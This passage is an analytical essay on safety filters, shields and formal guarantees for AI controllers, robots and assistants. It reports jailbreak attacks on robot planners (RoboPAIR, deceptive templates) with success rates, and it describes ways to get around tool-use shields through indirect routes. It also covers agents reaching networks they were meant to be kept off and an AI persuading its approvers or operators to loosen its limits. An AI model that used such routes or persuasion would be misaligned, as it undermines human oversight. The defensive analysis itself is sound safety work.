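A cooling plant does well on all six. The learned controller acts only through the settings of chillers, pumps and valves, provided engineers have confirmed that its computer has no other connections. Thermometers and flow meters measure the state. Servers can't give off more heat than the electricity they draw, so their power supply limits how large a disturbance can come from inside the building. Harm depends mostly on temperatures, flow rates and how often a chiller starts, and the managers in Luo and colleagues' trials wrote 83 rules covering such quantities.

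The plant also warms slowly enough for a backup to act. Suppose the servers produce a megawatt of heat and the cooling loop holds 50 cubic metres of water (illustrative figures). If every chiller stopped, the water would warm by about one degree every three and a half minutes. If the controller decides every five minutes, even its worst possible decision would warm the water by only 1.4 degrees before the older rule-based controller took over. The task is also still useful when actions are limited, since the learned controllers in those trials saved energy within their limits.

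It is harder to judge whether bounded actions suit a robot arm working among people. The arm acts through its motors, its gripper and whatever the gripper is holding. A push that is harmless from a padded gripper can drive a knife into someone's hand, so limiting contact force is not enough unless the designer also controls which tools the arm may pick up. The arm's motion is easy to model, but the designer has to assume a top speed for the people around it, and a camera may miss someone behind a shelf.

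Stopping is usually safe, and the robot arm can do it quickly. But if the arm has trapped a hand against a table, stopping keeps the hand trapped, so the backup controller must also release the pressure. Whether the task is still worth doing under these limits depends mostly on how often people come close to the arm.

### Robots that take instructions in words

The arm becomes harder to assess if it takes instructions in ordinary language, because someone may ask it to do harm. Some of these robots use a large language model (LLM) to plan steps such as "go to the kitchen", which conventional software carries out. Others use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

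The barrier-function filters described earlier can limit these movements too. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), researchers have added them to vision-language-action models to avoid collisions and to enforce rules that depend on what the objects are. Such models often produce a short sequence of actions at a time, so *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) proposes a filter that corrects the whole sequence and keeps the robot a minimum distance from an obstacle throughout. In a test on a real robot, the arm went around a bottle and still finished its task. Other work, such as *VLPSA* (2026), aims to prevent collisions with any part of the robot's body, since an elbow can hit someone while the gripper stays clear.

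These filters limit motion, and a distance rule doesn't take the motion's purpose into account. It applies the same limits to a bottle of water and a bottle of acid, and it would let the robot pour either one over a laptop from a safe distance.

Even some simple physical harms are hard to express as distances. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) studies filters that learn to recognise danger from camera images, which they compress into 512 or more numbers. One such filter prevented a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. Designers often train these filters on examples labelled only as safe or unsafe, so the filters can't rank two actions by safety until the last moment. The paper proposes a smoother measure of danger. But with so many variables, calculating the safe set exactly is infeasible, so the filter lacks the guarantee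 that an exact calculation would provide.

Filtering can also make the model itself perform worse. A correction may put the robot in a position that the model's training demonstrations never covered, and the model may then request a poor action. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to prevent this by training on more varied demonstrations.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks the meaning of a robot's plan. The designer gives it general rules in English. In the experiments, these were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of potentially hazardous areas. A second LLM, which never sees the user's request, reads these rules and the robot's current map of places and objects. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies and writes the result in linear temporal logic, the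 notation used for shields. A conventional program then checks the planner's proposed steps against this formula. If they comply, the robot carries them out; otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies the formula.

For example, a user may tell the robot to find a person and collide with them. If the map shows nobody, RoboGuard lets the robot explore. Once a person appears on the map, RoboGuard adds a rule against driving into them.

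The researchers tested 70 harmful requests in three simulated environments. Some of the attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that writes prompts designed to overcome an LLM's safety training.

| Type of request | Harmful plans carried out, no RoboGuard | Harmful plans carried out, with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
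| RoboPAIR, aimed at the planner alone | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's internal state | not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a physical robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests. Even if those trials were independent, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formula, whatever the planner proposes. All the failures therefore came from formulas that did not capture the danger, for instance because the second LLM had not identified a hammer as a possible weapon. Removing that LLM's step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of attacks in one set of tests from 4.3% to 12.8%. The proof also assumes that the robot's map is accurate.

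A failure rate of 5.2% is far lower than 92.3%, but it is still much too high for a machine that could kill someone. If each request had a 5.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 independent requests would succeed at least once about two times in three. A designer should therefore keep the limits on force and speed underneath a system like RoboGuard, so that a misunderstood instruction can do only limited damage.

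Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour. In their design, large pretrained models help build an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects and their locations, but do not control the machine directly. Formal checks then use that description. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors carry over into the description, so the checks should not treat it as certain.

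### An assistant that sends messages and runs code

A general-purpose assistant built on a language model fails most of the six questions once it can send messages and run code. Code it runs can contact other programs, and its messages reach people, who can do almost anything. In 2026, AI agents reached networks their operators had meant to keep them off, so an assessor should test any claim that a system is isolated. The relevant state includes what other people believe, which no sensor measures, and nobody has a model that predicts what a reader will do next within a known error bound.

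The assistant also can't always return to a safe condition. The operator can stop the program at once but can't unsend a message, much as an insulin pump can't take back a dose. One remedy is to hold each message for ten minutes or until a person approves it, which creates a safe condition but slows the assistant down.

Rules on tool use can still prevent some harms. An ordinary program between the language model and its tools can act as a shield that permits only certain recipients, folders and commands. It can also enforce rules about the order of actions. For example, it can block messages outside the company once the assistant has opened a confidential file, and for this it only has to record that such a file was opened. Like the morphine pump, the shield should also limit totals, such as the amount the assistant spends in a day.

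Such a rule covers only the routes the designer thought of. If the assistant copies the confidential file to a shared folder and another program emails that folder's contents to a customer, the customer receives the file even though the shield enforced its rule. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own folder, but it's much harder to prove that none of its permitted requests will trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server, because the proof would need a model of that server too.

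An AI assistant is better suited to bounded actions if its designer narrows its job. For example, an assistant that analyses a spreadsheet on a computer with no network connection, and returns only a table of numbers, keeps most of its usefulness for that job. It also has few enough ways to affect the outside world that the designer can list them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending mathematical safety guarantees to AI in general. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, such as a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

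Narrow control already has all three. For the vehicle approaching a wall, the world model is the earlier equation in which a disturbance w, never more than W, adds to the command u. The safety specification is the constraint set, d ≥ 0. The verifier checks that the vehicle never leaves the safe set already worked out for this case, where

h = d − v²/(2(b − W))

is zero or more. Under full braking, h changes at a rate of v(b − w)/(b − W) − v. Because w is never more than W, this rate is never negative while the vehicle is approaching the wall, so h can't fall below zero. Since d is at least as large as h, the vehicle can't hit the wall.

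Finding a suitable h may take a lot of work, but checking it took one line of algebra. An untrusted AI could therefore search for the proof, and a small trusted program could check it.

The difficulty grows as the specification covers more. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. A hand-written formal rule for a limited property, such as the one about the wall, is at level 3. Level 2 is a natural-language rule that an opaque AI system interprets. RoboGuard is close to level 2, because an LLM decides what the English rules mean in each situation and no person checks the resulting formula.

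Errors in the world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step. A proof over n steps then supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the machine makes ten decisions a second, this lower limit falls to about 96.5% after an hour.

They therefore want monitors that check for signs during operation that the world model is wrong. They also call for a trustworthy backup, since the controller of a moving car can't safely be switched off. In their driving example, the backup has to meet fewer safety rules but relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. This is close to a Simplex architecture that also checks its plant model during operation. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. A shorter period also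 makes the proof easier.

### Why the Safeguarded AI programme turned to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on safety guarantees for AI in critical uses. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under such guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

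ARIA has since changed its plans twice. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it had cancelled a planned effort to develop specialised AI for the programme because it now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities. It later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

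By late 2026 the programme's main application was cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects that share £22 million and test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. One of their aims is to contain AI agents. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter. This result is encouraging for limits on software agents because a verified operating system could stop an agent from bypassing the program that checks its tool use.

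Ammann still lists physical control as a later application, with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify as one system. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, so it may not test such a system at scale. ARIA made the change because of the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, which isn't evidence that such controllers fail.

### How far can formal guarantees extend?

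Software suits formal proof because engineers can describe a program exactly. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the physical and social world cannot be described as exactly. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but that proof did not cover the landing. In one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions.

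Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are even harder to model. To prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The necessary measurements are also missing, and they would be hard to collect. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would have to inspect the machine to check that it matched the proof.

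Some of these objections also apply to narrow control, but in a narrow system such as brakes, engineers can measure the model's error and allow for it. Nobody knows how to do that for the effects of a new virus or a political message.

Advocates reply that guarantees can be useful without covering everything. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove that it refuses every match. They would not need to simulate the human body to do this, although the synthesiser would miss any dangerous sequence not on the list. Omohundro has also replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems to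 be verifiable, so they need not verify arbitrary ones.

This is a good answer about narrow guarantees, but the 2024 proposal also includes much broader ones. It describes an AI that would verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given DNA sequence stays below a set limit, and a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Dickson's objections apply fully to these broader guarantees. He also expects formal verification to keep improving the safety of cars and drones, so the two sides disagree less about such machines than about other uses of AI.

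In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark goes further and argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But drug regulators rely on clinical trials rather than proofs, so the comparison supports measured estimates at least as well as formal guarantees. His technical example was a small neural network that had learned to add, from which researchers extracted a program and proved that it worked for all numbers. He called this a toy example, and nobody has an equally exact definition of what a general-purpose assistant should do. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

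### Advice and persuasion

A common objection to bounded actions is that an AI can get around any limit on its actuators by persuading people to act for it. For example, an AI that only displays text has no motors, but a reader who follows its advice may do serious damage.

The objection is weaker when the limit is built into the equipment. To get more than 2 kW from a 2 kW heater, the AI would have to persuade someone to replace the element, which is slower than turning up a dial and easier for others to notice.

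It is also weaker when the AI has no practical way to argue. Suppose a cooling controller picks one of 16 settings every five minutes. In an hour it can transmit 48 bits, about as much as six typed characters, and its operators don't read the settings as messages. The controller may still influence them by working well enough that they loosen its limits. They should therefore base any loosening on new evidence about the plant rather than on a good record under the old limits.

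The objection succeeds against a general-purpose assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves explain why it is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. Forbidding only advice that the AI believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler stand-in, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

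Human approval is a weaker safeguard for an assistant than for a machine, because the assistant may persuade the person who approves its actions. A designer can reduce this risk by showing that person only the proposed action and independent evidence about its effects, without the assistant's arguments. RoboGuard similarly keeps the user's request away from the LLM that interprets the safety rules. Withholding the assistant's arguments helps when the output is a payment or a change to a file, but not when the output is advice, because a limit that stopped advice from influencing anyone would also make it useless.
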